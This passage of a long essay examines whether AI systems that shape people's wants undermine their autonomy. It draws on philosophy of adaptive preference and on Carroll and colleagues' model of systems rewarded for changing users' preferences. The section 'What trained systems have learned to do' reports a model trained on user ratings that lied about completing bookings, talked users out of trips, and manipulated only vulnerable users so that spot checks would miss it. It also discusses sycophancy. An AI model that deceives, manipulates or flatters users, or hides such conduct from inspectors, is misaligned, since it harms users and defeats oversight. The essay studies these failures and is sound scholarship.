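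The words "in the appropriate way" exclude cases where an injustice produces a want only by accident. Suppose a kidnapper holds a man for years in a room with a piano and little else, and the man comes out with a lasting love of playing. The kidnapping caused the love, but its injustice had nothing to do with the music, so the love is his own. Enoch admits he has no precise rule for such cases. On his account, the person loses more autonomy the graver the injustice is and the more it contributes to the want.

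The fox passes this test unless someone wrongly took grapes that belonged to him. Enoch thinks the fox changed his mind for the wrong kind of reason, like someone who believes that the number of stars is even because he was paid to believe it. He regards that as a failure of rationality that does not reduce the fox's autonomy. But he presents injustice as only one way a want can fall short, so a want that passes his test may still fail for another reason, such as resting on a false belief.

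In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) offers a counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society prides himself on needing nobody's help. He can't end the persecution alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and over the years he comes to value working with them more than he would value winning by himself. Oppression shaped this preference directly, yet the preference seems to be his own. Enoch could answer that the man has since made it his own, or that oppression only introduced him to something good, as the kidnapping did with the piano. Either answer is plausible, but both rely mostly on the vague parts of the condition.

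Pettigrew also objects that Enoch's account may be circular. Whether a society is unjust depends partly on whether its members get what they want, leaving out any wants that injustice has distorted. But on Enoch's account, whether injustice has distorted those wants depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew imagines a system designed to give people exactly the preferences it then satisfies. Women have only caring roles open to them and become moderately altruistic, while men have roles that reward self-interest and become moderately self-centred. Neither set of preferences is bad in itself, and everyone is satisfied. If the preferences are sound, it is hard to call the society oppressive, and if it is not oppressive, nothing is wrong with the preferences. But it is just as consistent to hold that the preferences are distorted and the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that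 there may be no fact about which view is right.

A society of contented people whose machines formed their wants would raise the same difficulty. One response is to find an injustice that does not depend on what these people want. Enoch allows that an earlier violation of someone's autonomy can undermine her later preferences. A company that secretly steered its users for profit, for example, would have wronged them from the start, whatever they later came to want. This argument gives no reason to object to machines that serve their users openly, which are the kind the five premises assume.

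### When nothing is out of reach

The hungry wife, the fox and the activist all have too few options, and philosophers designed these tests for cases like theirs. Applying the tests to someone who can have almost anything is an inference that goes beyond what those philosophers wrote.

Suppose Farah's AI assistant ranks every evening class, walking group and concert in her city for her, since nobody could read all ten thousand listings. She chooses for herself, nearly always from the top five. After ten years she loves pottery and has no interest in choral singing, which the assistant never ranked higher than fortieth.

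Strictly speaking, Farah has not adapted to anything, because the choir was always open to her. Unlike the fox, who had to talk himself out of wanting the grapes, she never thought about singing. In practice, though, an option she never looks at is about as far out of reach as the grapes. If Elster was concerned with wants that come to fit what is within reach, his concern could be extended to wants that come to fit what is easy to find. But the extended test would also count against wants formed by how a library shelves its books or by growing up in a village with only one sports club.

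Colburn's test is whether the ordering would have influenced Farah if she had known about it. It might well have. In "Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged" (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical directive about their medical care at the end of life. Some were told that the form had a default designed to influence them, and it influenced them about as much as it did the others. An influence that still works after it is disclosed is not covert, so Farah's love of pottery may pass the test. But a disclosed influence could still work merely because people can't be bothered to resist it, which would hardly show independence. Colburn allows for this, since he claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, not that it is sufficient.

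An honest ordering does Farah no injustice, so she passes Enoch's test too. Enoch also accepts the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an autonomous life needs enough good and varied options. Farah's city offers her that range, but if options have to reach her attention to count, an assistant that keeps showing her variations on her last choice could deprive her of it without hiding anything. This is probably the most useful of the extensions, because the other tests examine wants one at a time. There is nothing wrong with liking pottery, so those tests would miss Farah's problem, if she has one, which is that she never came to want other things.

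### How people come to value new things

Nobody can start to love classical music just by deciding to. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes how people come to hold new values, using the example of a student in a music appreciation class who does not yet enjoy classical music. The student suspects that there is something in the music she cannot hear yet, and she is working to become someone who can. Until then, she may have to promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. A student who wanted only a good grade would have an ordinary reason to attend, and one who already loved the music would hardly need the class.

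Callard calls the student's reason "proleptic", meaning it stands in for a better reason the student expects to grasp later. Callard thinks people can acquire values rationally in this way, and that the new value is partly the student's own achievement, however much her teachers helped.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul is more doubtful about how far people can choose such changes rationally. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also change what she cares about. Having a first child often does both. A woman deciding whether to have one can't know what it will be like for her, and it isn't clear whether she should go by the preferences she has now or the ones she would have as a mother. Paul suggests that she ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. Callard responds that such a change seldom comes from one decision,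 and that people can approach parenthood over years, learning to value it as they go.

A good assistant could help Paul's prospective mother by telling her how millions of similar women felt after becoming mothers, but it could not settle which of her preferences ought to count. What it should do for Callard's student is less clear. She would never hear the symphony if the assistant played only what she enjoys now. If it found an effortless way to make her love the symphony, she would gain a pleasure but miss the work that would have made the new value partly her own doing.

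Less dramatic choices also seem to form preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) describe a loop in which people act on their preferences and then come to prefer what they have done. They also note that people tend to prefer activities they find easy, and that practice makes activities easier.

In Jack Brehm's classic 1956 experiment, women rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated them again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this pattern could appear even if choosing did not change preferences, because the choice also reveals which appliance each woman already slightly preferred. That same year, Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people to choose between holiday destinations without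 seeing which was which. People then gave higher ratings to the destination they believed they had chosen, but the ratings did not rise when a computer made the selection.

People may come to prefer something simply because they believe they chose it. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most people did not notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they had never made. In a later study, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had missed a switch tended to prefer the substituted face when they chose again.

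If choosing helps to form values, delegating choices removes one of the ways they form. On this evidence, Nadia would be slower to like botany because her assistant openly chose it, while Farah, who picked pottery from a list, would come to like it as though the idea had been hers. An assistant that arranges options might then influence its user's wants more than one that decides for her, even though she seems to keep more freedom. But this infers a lot from small changes in how people rate holidays and faces, and people also learn to love much that they never chose, including their brothers and sisters.

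### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, that AI systems could go wrong either by changing people's values illegitimately or by preventing legitimate changes. The second danger is easy to overlook because the person feels well served. If Ines's assistant learned her values when she was twenty-five and arranged everything to suit them, she could reach sixty without encountering a reason to revise them.

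For Ammann, whether a value change is legitimate depends on how it happens, not on which value results. A person might come to love jazz because she suspects she is missing something and keeps going to concerts, much like Callard's student, or because an app kept playing it until she gave in. Roughly, Ammann considers a change legitimate if the person can see where it is leading and can stop or redirect it.

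People endorse some changes, such as becoming a parent, both before and after, but cannot stop them halfway. People also use their self-determination to restrict their later selves, as when a gambler has himself barred from every casino in town, and then it is unclear whether the earlier or the later self's control should count. The condition therefore works better as a warning sign than as a definition.

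Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They draw on several existing standards rather than a single test. An influence should engage the person's capacity to reflect, put her interests ahead of the influencer's, and help her towards her goals without replacing them. It should also respect her "preference-change preferences", her views about how her preferences may change. Someone might be glad to have friends argue her out of an opinion but resent an advertisement that changed it.

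This last standard is attractive because each person sets her own terms. But a system able to change her tastes could presumably change her terms as well, and then she would approve of everything it did. Using the terms she held before the influence began would help with adults, but it would also bind them to opinions they may have had good reason to drop.

The law does not yet deal with this problem. Franklin and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibited subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also makes harm a condition of its ban on manipulation. If a system gave people new wants, satisfied those wants and left everybody content, a regulator would struggle to identify the harm.

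### A child, a convert, the fox and Farah

Each test can be applied to a child whose parents send him to cello lessons, a man whose friend argues him into vegetarianism, the fox, and Farah. The entries for Farah, and several of the other entries, are inferences from the conditions.

| A want is less a person's own if... | Child taught the cello | Convert persuaded by argument | The fox | Farah, after ten years of ordered options |
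|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: it came to fit her options behind her back | Passes, unless he likes the cello only because he could have nothing else | Passes | Fails | Passes strictly, since nothing was unavailable |
| Colburn: a covert influence explains it | Passes, because lessons work in the open | Passes, if the argument is what moved him | Fails | Passes if the ordering would have worked openly |
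| Enoch: injustice towards her shaped it | Passes, unless the teaching was cruel | Passes | Passes, unless someone wrongfully took the grapes | Passes if the assistant treated her fairly |
| Ammann: she could not follow and steer the change | Doubtful, because a small child can steer very little | Passes, since he could object at any step | Fails | Depends on whether she could see and alter the ordering |
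| Franklin and colleagues: the influence was not permissible | Passes if it serves his interests, though he has few views on how his tastes may change | Passes | Unclear, because nobody influenced him | Depends on whether she accepted the ordering and it served her goals |

The convert does best because he was given an argument, which he could answer. Real conversions often involve more than an argument. If he gave up meat mainly because he was in love with his friend, and would not have given it up had he realised this was why, he fails Colburn's test even though the argument was a good one.

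Children are a problem for any test that relies on consent or control. A six-year-old sent to cello lessons did not agree to have his tastes changed, yet hardly anyone thinks that his love of music as an adult belongs to his parents. The most likely explanation is that the lessons made him better able to judge the tastes they gave him. At sixteen he can give up the cello and know what he is giving up. He can also tell good playing from bad, which he could not have done without the lessons.

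If Farah's assistant is honest, she passes most of the tests, so its influence on her wants does not show that they belong to anyone else. The claim that AI systems would come to form people's wants is therefore less alarming than it sounds, at least for systems that work openly and serve their users. But unlike the cello lessons, ten years of well-ordered lists may not have made her any better at judging what they led her to like. She also knows very little about what else she might have enjoyed, though she knows a great deal about pottery.

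Enoch suggests that a person may be able to make a doubtful preference her own by understanding how she came to have it and then endorsing it, provided her motives for endorsing it are not doubtful in the same way. Farah could try this by starting at the fortieth listing one evening and going to a choir rehearsal. One rehearsal would probably not be enough, since Callard's student needs a whole course before she can hear what is in the music. If Farah gave singing a fair trial and went back to her pottery, it is hard to see how anyone could still object to where the preference came from.

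## Systems that score better by changing what people want

Farah's love of pottery did not improve her assistant's score, but many systems do score better when people's tastes change. Their developers train them to raise a number, such as how often users click or how highly they rate a reply. A system can raise that number by giving people more of what they want or by getting them to want something easier to supply. Similarly, a restaurant with a bad cook could satisfy more customers if it could make them crave toast.

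Nobody has to plan this. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a system try many actions and strengthens those that lead to higher scores. If a pattern of recommendations raises Farah's ratings by making her easier to please, training strengthens that pattern, just as it would strengthen the system's ability to find good classes.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of systems that gradually shift their users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions, and calls this "preference laundering". Such systems serve somebody other than the user, so the assumptions behind the five premises exclude them. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that even a system built purely to satisfy its user can score better by changing what she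 wants, and the assumptions do not exclude this problem.

### A model in which wants can change

Engineers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The process is "Markov" because those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Because R never changes, the model treats a person's wants as fixed.

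Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds θ, which stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function becomes

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the same event can score differently depending on which θ does the scoring. The model treats a person who has learned a relevant fact and a person who has fallen for a trick in the same way, since θ has changed in both.

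To add up the scores, the developer has to decide whose evaluation counts at each step. One natural answer is the person as she is at the time. Over H steps, the system then maximises

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₍H₋₁₎(s₍H₋₁₎, a₍H₋₁₎, s_H).

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. They argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time do roughly this, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

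### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob scores exposure at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at +100. The original Bob scores the recommender doing nothing at 10 per step. Carroll and colleagues give that value in a second example with the same mathematical structure.

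The first exposure scores −100 because the original Bob evaluates it. The converted Bob evaluates the rest, so each scores +100. Constant influence therefore totals −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing totals 10H.

| Steps (H) | Always influence Bob | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 200 = 100 | 30 |
| 10 | −100 + 900 = 800 | 100 |

Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, but influence scores higher over three or more. If the original Bob scored all ten steps, influence would total −1,000 and doing nothing 100. If the converted Bob scored them, influence would total 1,000 and doing nothing −1,000, because he scores each step of being left alone at −100. No policy is best by both the original and the converted Bob's scores, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

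The result does not depend on Bob's particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about simple cases in which a person has two possible outlooks and cannot return to the first. If the average score per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without the change, the best policy over a long enough period always changes the person, because the gains eventually outweigh any one-off loss of score, however large.

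Making systems plan only a step or two ahead would protect Bob, but it would encourage clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But a system that plans further ahead may also learn to make people addicted, which takes longer than misleading them with a headline.

Real-time reward can favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the original person scores doing nothing at 5 and an intervention at 0, while the changed person scores them at 25 and 20, so both would rather the system did nothing. But because the changed person scores both options higher, over ten steps the system can total 185 by intervening nine times and then doing nothing on the last step, compared with 50 for doing nothing throughout.

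A hedonist might welcome this result. If the marks measure how happy people feel, a person is better off at 20 than at 5, whatever either version of her says about the intervention. Carroll and colleagues would instead respect her judgement, since both versions of her agree. Their position is easier to defend if the marks are clicks or ratings, because a person may give more of these without being any happier.

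### Holding people to their old wants

Developers could instead score every step by the person's initial preferences, θ₀. A system would then seem to have no reason to change her, because her new evaluations would not count. This works in the original Bob example, where the recommender does not change him.

But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, its best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he lost interest, the system would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time what he wants might not help, because the system has kept him in the same state of mind and he will probably repeat his earlier answer.

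Their example of a therapy chatbot is closer to ordinary life. The chatbot learns what its user, Charlie, wants at a time when he approves of some unhealthy habits of thought. Developers then train it to satisfy those wants over many conversations, so it encourages the habits even if Charlie would have come to question them by himself. Ines's assistant would have the same fault if it kept serving the values she had at twenty-five.

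Serving a person's original wants can also turn him into someone who rejects those wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would come to hate the life. A system that maximises the original Derek's evaluation pushes him into poetry and keeps him writing, even though the later Derek scores every step at −10.

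Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, which is a good reason for the assistant to help him start. It is a much weaker defense of keeping him at it once he no longer wants to be a poet, because the assistant is then overruling the present Derek, and the earlier one no longer exists.

### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer might choose. In the table, Bob starts with his original outlook, and both men use the system for more than two steps.

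| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Permits unwanted influence when the changed person gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Permits almost any influence, because earlier objections do not count |
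| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep a converted Bob converted | Pushes him into poetry and keeps him there | Permits unwanted influence and can lock in old wants |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Permits some unwanted influence and gives up on helping people's wants improve |
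| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how his evaluations develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often recommends inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone, but would keep a converted Bob converted | Pushes him into poetry | Permits influence that pays off at once and limits what the system can do |
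| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Permits whatever influence that version favours |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often recommends inaction |

Final reward makes use of hindsight, which often improves people's judgement, but it would favour converting Bob even if the system had only one step, because the converted Bob would score that step at 100. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people compare finished replies and the developer trains the model on their verdicts. People reach those verdicts after the reply has already affected them, so this training can reward flattery.

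Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person gives it an expected total score at least as high as that of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where no version's score can be raised without lowering another's. The original Bob scores any exposure to conspiracy theories below doing nothing, so the recommender does nothing.

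This is safe, but it could stop a system from doing much good. Callard's music student may give low ratings to the first symphonies she hears, and her present self could then veto the course that would teach her to love them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may often be the only policy that passes. They suggest that developers should then perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

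Some of the objectives also need a clear definition of doing nothing. A recommender has to show something, and any order favours some of the options. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Farah's assistant could have listed the ten thousand activities alphabetically, but that would have influenced her too, probably towards activities near the top of the list, such as archery.

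### Why the numbers cannot choose between selves

In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she would be tired again.

Diana's case has the same actions, transitions and scores as Bob's, and only the story differs. Many people would want the recommender to leave Bob alone but would see some reason to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the mathematics has to treat both cases alike, so if those intuitions are right, every such rule gets one of the cases wrong.

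A critic can reply that the model leaves out what distinguishes these cases. The conspiracy theories may be false, for example, and Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she wanted someone to overrule her when she was tired. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant and express it as scores.

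The critic is right that a richer model could separate the two cases. But someone would first have to judge which self has authority, by deciding that truth and consent are the facts to add and that they count for more than how pleased Bob or Diana is afterwards.

Letting each self say how strongly it objects would not solve the problem either. The original Bob could protect himself by raising his objection from −100 to −10,000, but the converted Bob could then raise his own score for exposure to outweigh it, and neither would have a reason to stop. The model also gives people no direct way to score changes in themselves rather than actions by the system, so it cannot easily represent what Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences.

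People's evaluations change even when no AI system is influencing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to these 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved difficult trade-offs.

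Some participants' answers seemed to change because they simplified their approach over time, taking fewer facts about the patients into account. Other participants' answers varied with no clear pattern, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither. The later answer is probably better if a participant changed it after careful thought, and probably isn't if she was tired, but a list of her choices looks the same in either case.

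### Who would set the standard

Later proposals try to make the judgement that Carroll and colleagues' model leaves open. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want developers to regulate how people's preferences change over time instead of satisfying current ones. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. On their view, people construct all of these partly by using technology, so developers cannot build a system that leaves them unchanged.

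They say that on a good path, a person's values should stay coherent, rest on sound knowledge and be protected from manipulation. She should endorse those values on reflection, and the process should leave her more capable of acting under uncertainty. These conditions could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because Bob's new outlook may rest on falsehoods, while Diana might endorse the nudges even if she had a whole day to think about them.

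Kanwal and Tran describe this as a control problem, an engineer's term for keeping something on course. Somebody has to set the target, just as somebody has to set a thermostat's temperature. The user can partly set it by saying what she endorses on reflection. But the converted Bob may reflect at length and endorse his new outlook, so protecting him depends on an outside judgement that his beliefs are unsound. That judgement is easy if he thinks the moon landings were fake, but few people would want a software company to judge whether their religion is sound.

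Kanwal and Tran point out that societies already shape preferences deliberately, for example through moral education and anti-smoking campaigns. These precedents are helpful because people know who is responsible. Parents can complain to a school, and voters can replace a health minister. A company that steers its users' values would need to be at least as open to challenge, particularly because its users would struggle to tell which of their values it had steered.

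Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that the problem starts with representing people's values as rankings. A ranking can show that a man puts his career before his relationships, but not whether he does so out of ambition or because of pressure from his father. They propose "thick models of value", which record why people care about something and how their values fit together. They want institutions such as companies and markets to use these models too, because a user's wish for friendship can otherwise become a target for daily users, and then for quarterly revenue.

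This addresses the problem in the examples of Bob and Diana. If a system had information that Bob read about politics in order to understand it, it could identify false theories as unhelpful to him, however much he came to enjoy them. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an assistant that asks a user what she means by health. She answers that she wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

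Edelman and colleagues say that their approach imposes no single vision of flourishing. They compare thick models to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. The models are meant to separate what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions. Whoever defines the models therefore has considerable power over people with unusual values, such as a hermit whose solitude might look to most people like a symptom of illness. They also describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so it is not yet clear how it would treat the hermit.

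In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) notes that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, intensify or narrow, which is close to Galbraith's argument about production. Economists who measure progress by how well people's preferences are satisfied would count this as a success. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work.

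Ruan's alternative, Flourishing Value Theory, measures how much something adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The theory counts agency among those capabilities and sets thresholds below which gains elsewhere cannot make up for a loss. An economy that made everyone richer but left them unable to direct their own lives could therefore fail by this measure, even if they were satisfied. The theory agrees with premise 4 but cannot be used to prove that premise, because it already assumes that agency matters in this way.

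Ruan wants a "legitimate decision procedure" and explicit choices about who benefits, which dimensions count and where the thresholds lie before anyone calculates flourishing. This is more candid than hiding the choices inside a formula, and it lets a public process decide instead of an engineer. But the people taking part may already have wants that AI systems helped to form. If the converted Bobs are in the majority, a fair vote could set a standard under which their conversion is acceptable.

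### What trained systems have learned to do

Carroll and colleagues' examples show which policies would score best, but not whether training finds them. Early tests of this used simulated people. In "User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" (2023), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans trained a recommender on artificial users whose political views could shift. It learned to polarise them early on so that its later recommendations of partisan material would succeed more reliably. This resembles Bob's case, but the researchers had designed the users to be polarisable.

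In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained Llama towards replies that had earned a thumbs-up and away from those that had earned a thumbs-down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

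In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of going, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. These attempts are the study's clearest example of the behaviour the theory predicts, because the model could not give users what they wanted and learned to make them want it less.

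In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, which made users more likely to try it. But Williams and colleagues had programmed the users to enjoy the result and give higher ratings afterwards, which they acknowledge was unrealistic.

The researchers also made only some users easy to influence, describing them in the prompts as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when such users made up only 2 per cent of the total in therapy-like conversations, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else properly. An inspector who sampled a few dozen conversations could easily miss this.

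The safeguards tested in the study worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The study is good evidence that a model trained on people's ratings will learn to exploit their weaknesses if doing so earns higher ratings. It cannot show how many real people have those weaknesses, or whether a conversation would change what they want for more than a few minutes.

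Real users' ratings have since contributed to at least one similar failure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users found it excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had helped weaken the existing checks on flattery. The episode shows that the pressure exists outside simulations. But it does not show that the model gave users new wants, because people already want to hear that their ideas are brilliant.

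Training can also raise a score without satisfying or changing anybody. Developers often replace human judges with a preference model, which is trained to predict what people would prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as flattery, padding and vagueness had an average correlation of +0.36 with these models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A chatbot trained with such a model may learn to flatter because the model scores flattery highly, even though people on the whole slightly dislike it. Some bad behaviour that looks like an attempt to please or manipulate users may therefore come from the preference model's errors in predicting what they prefer.

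Experiments with real recommender systems have had mixed results. For three months around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political opinions more conservative. Switching it off did not reverse the change, partly because users kept following accounts they had started following while it was on.

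If the result from X holds more generally, the Facebook and Instagram experiment may have understated the influence of feeds, because it only removed an algorithm that people had already used for years. Neither experiment shows that the algorithm changed people because doing so raised its score. A feed may shift opinions as a side effect of showing posts that already get clicks. Political opinions are also only a small part of what people want.

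More recent tests directly measure what language models can do to people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tracks whether participants reverse a belief about public policy, sign a petition or donate money. Its financial tests also track whether they reverse their preferences about risk and how they invest a bonus. The risk measure is useful because a new attitude to risk is closer to a changed want than a new belief is. But these tests don't show whether training a model on people's satisfaction teaches it to change them.

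Researchers could test this directly by giving people one of two assistants for several months, only one of them trained on users' ratings. They could then check whether the people using that assistant had come to want more of what it could most easily supply. They would also need a group with no assistant, since participants in Keswani and colleagues' study, who had none, changed up to a fifth of their repeated answers within two weeks.

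## Whether judgement weakens when it is not used

An assistant could leave Ines's wants unchanged and still make her worse at judging them, because she no longer gets any practice. John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this worry in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that "the mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". He was criticising obedience to custom, and argued that people who do something because everybody does it make no choice, so they get no practice in recognising or wanting what is best.

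Mill's sentence is about how powers grow, so it supports premise 3, which is about losing them, only if we also assume that skills people already have fade without practice and that judgement about ends fades in the same way. We also have to assume that people don't notice the fading, because if they did, they could start practising again.

In a 1998 review, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lose trained skills they do not use, and lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones, so Mill's comparison of judgement with muscles may have been too hopeful. It is less clear what happens when people use a machine for only part of a task, or only some of the time, as most people do with AI.

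### Drivers, doctors and pupils

For *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal how much they had used GPS over their lives, then had them find objects in virtual mazes without it. Drivers with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory. About three years later, the researchers retested 13 of them, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply.

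The heavier users had turned to GPS for reasons other than feeling they had a poor sense of direction, and Dahmani and Bohbot take this as a sign that GPS caused the decline. But 13 people is a very small sample, and *How is GPS used?* describes other studies in which people who depend more on GPS rate their sense of direction as poorer. Some people may therefore rely on GPS because they already navigate badly.

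The evidence on doctors is better, because hospitals record what they find. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and an AI system can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, counting only the colonoscopies they did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal, since a change in the patients or the season could also explain it.

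A larger trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
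|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the system. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. The researchers had expected the improvement to last, so the trial went against both the hope that AI would teach doctors and the fear that it would deskill them.

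The Norwegian trial is evidence against a decline as large as the Polish one among experienced doctors, but it cannot rule out a smaller one. It also measured something slightly different, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The results may differ because the system never helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may not have come to rely on it. The Polish doctors were still working in centres that used AI, and may have paid less attention when they had to work without it, which would be a bad habit rather than a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though it is based on past records of only six doctors.

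For pupils, the kind of help seems to matter most. "Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning" (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hinting version by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hinting version scored about the same as them.

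*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* also found that AI can help people learn. In its experiment, 274 participants worked on maths problems. Those who received explanations written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those without help.

The Turkish pupils who did badly were still learning the skill, so they had not lost it. Their results therefore support Mill's sentence as he wrote it better than they support premise 3.

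### Following answers without checking them

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

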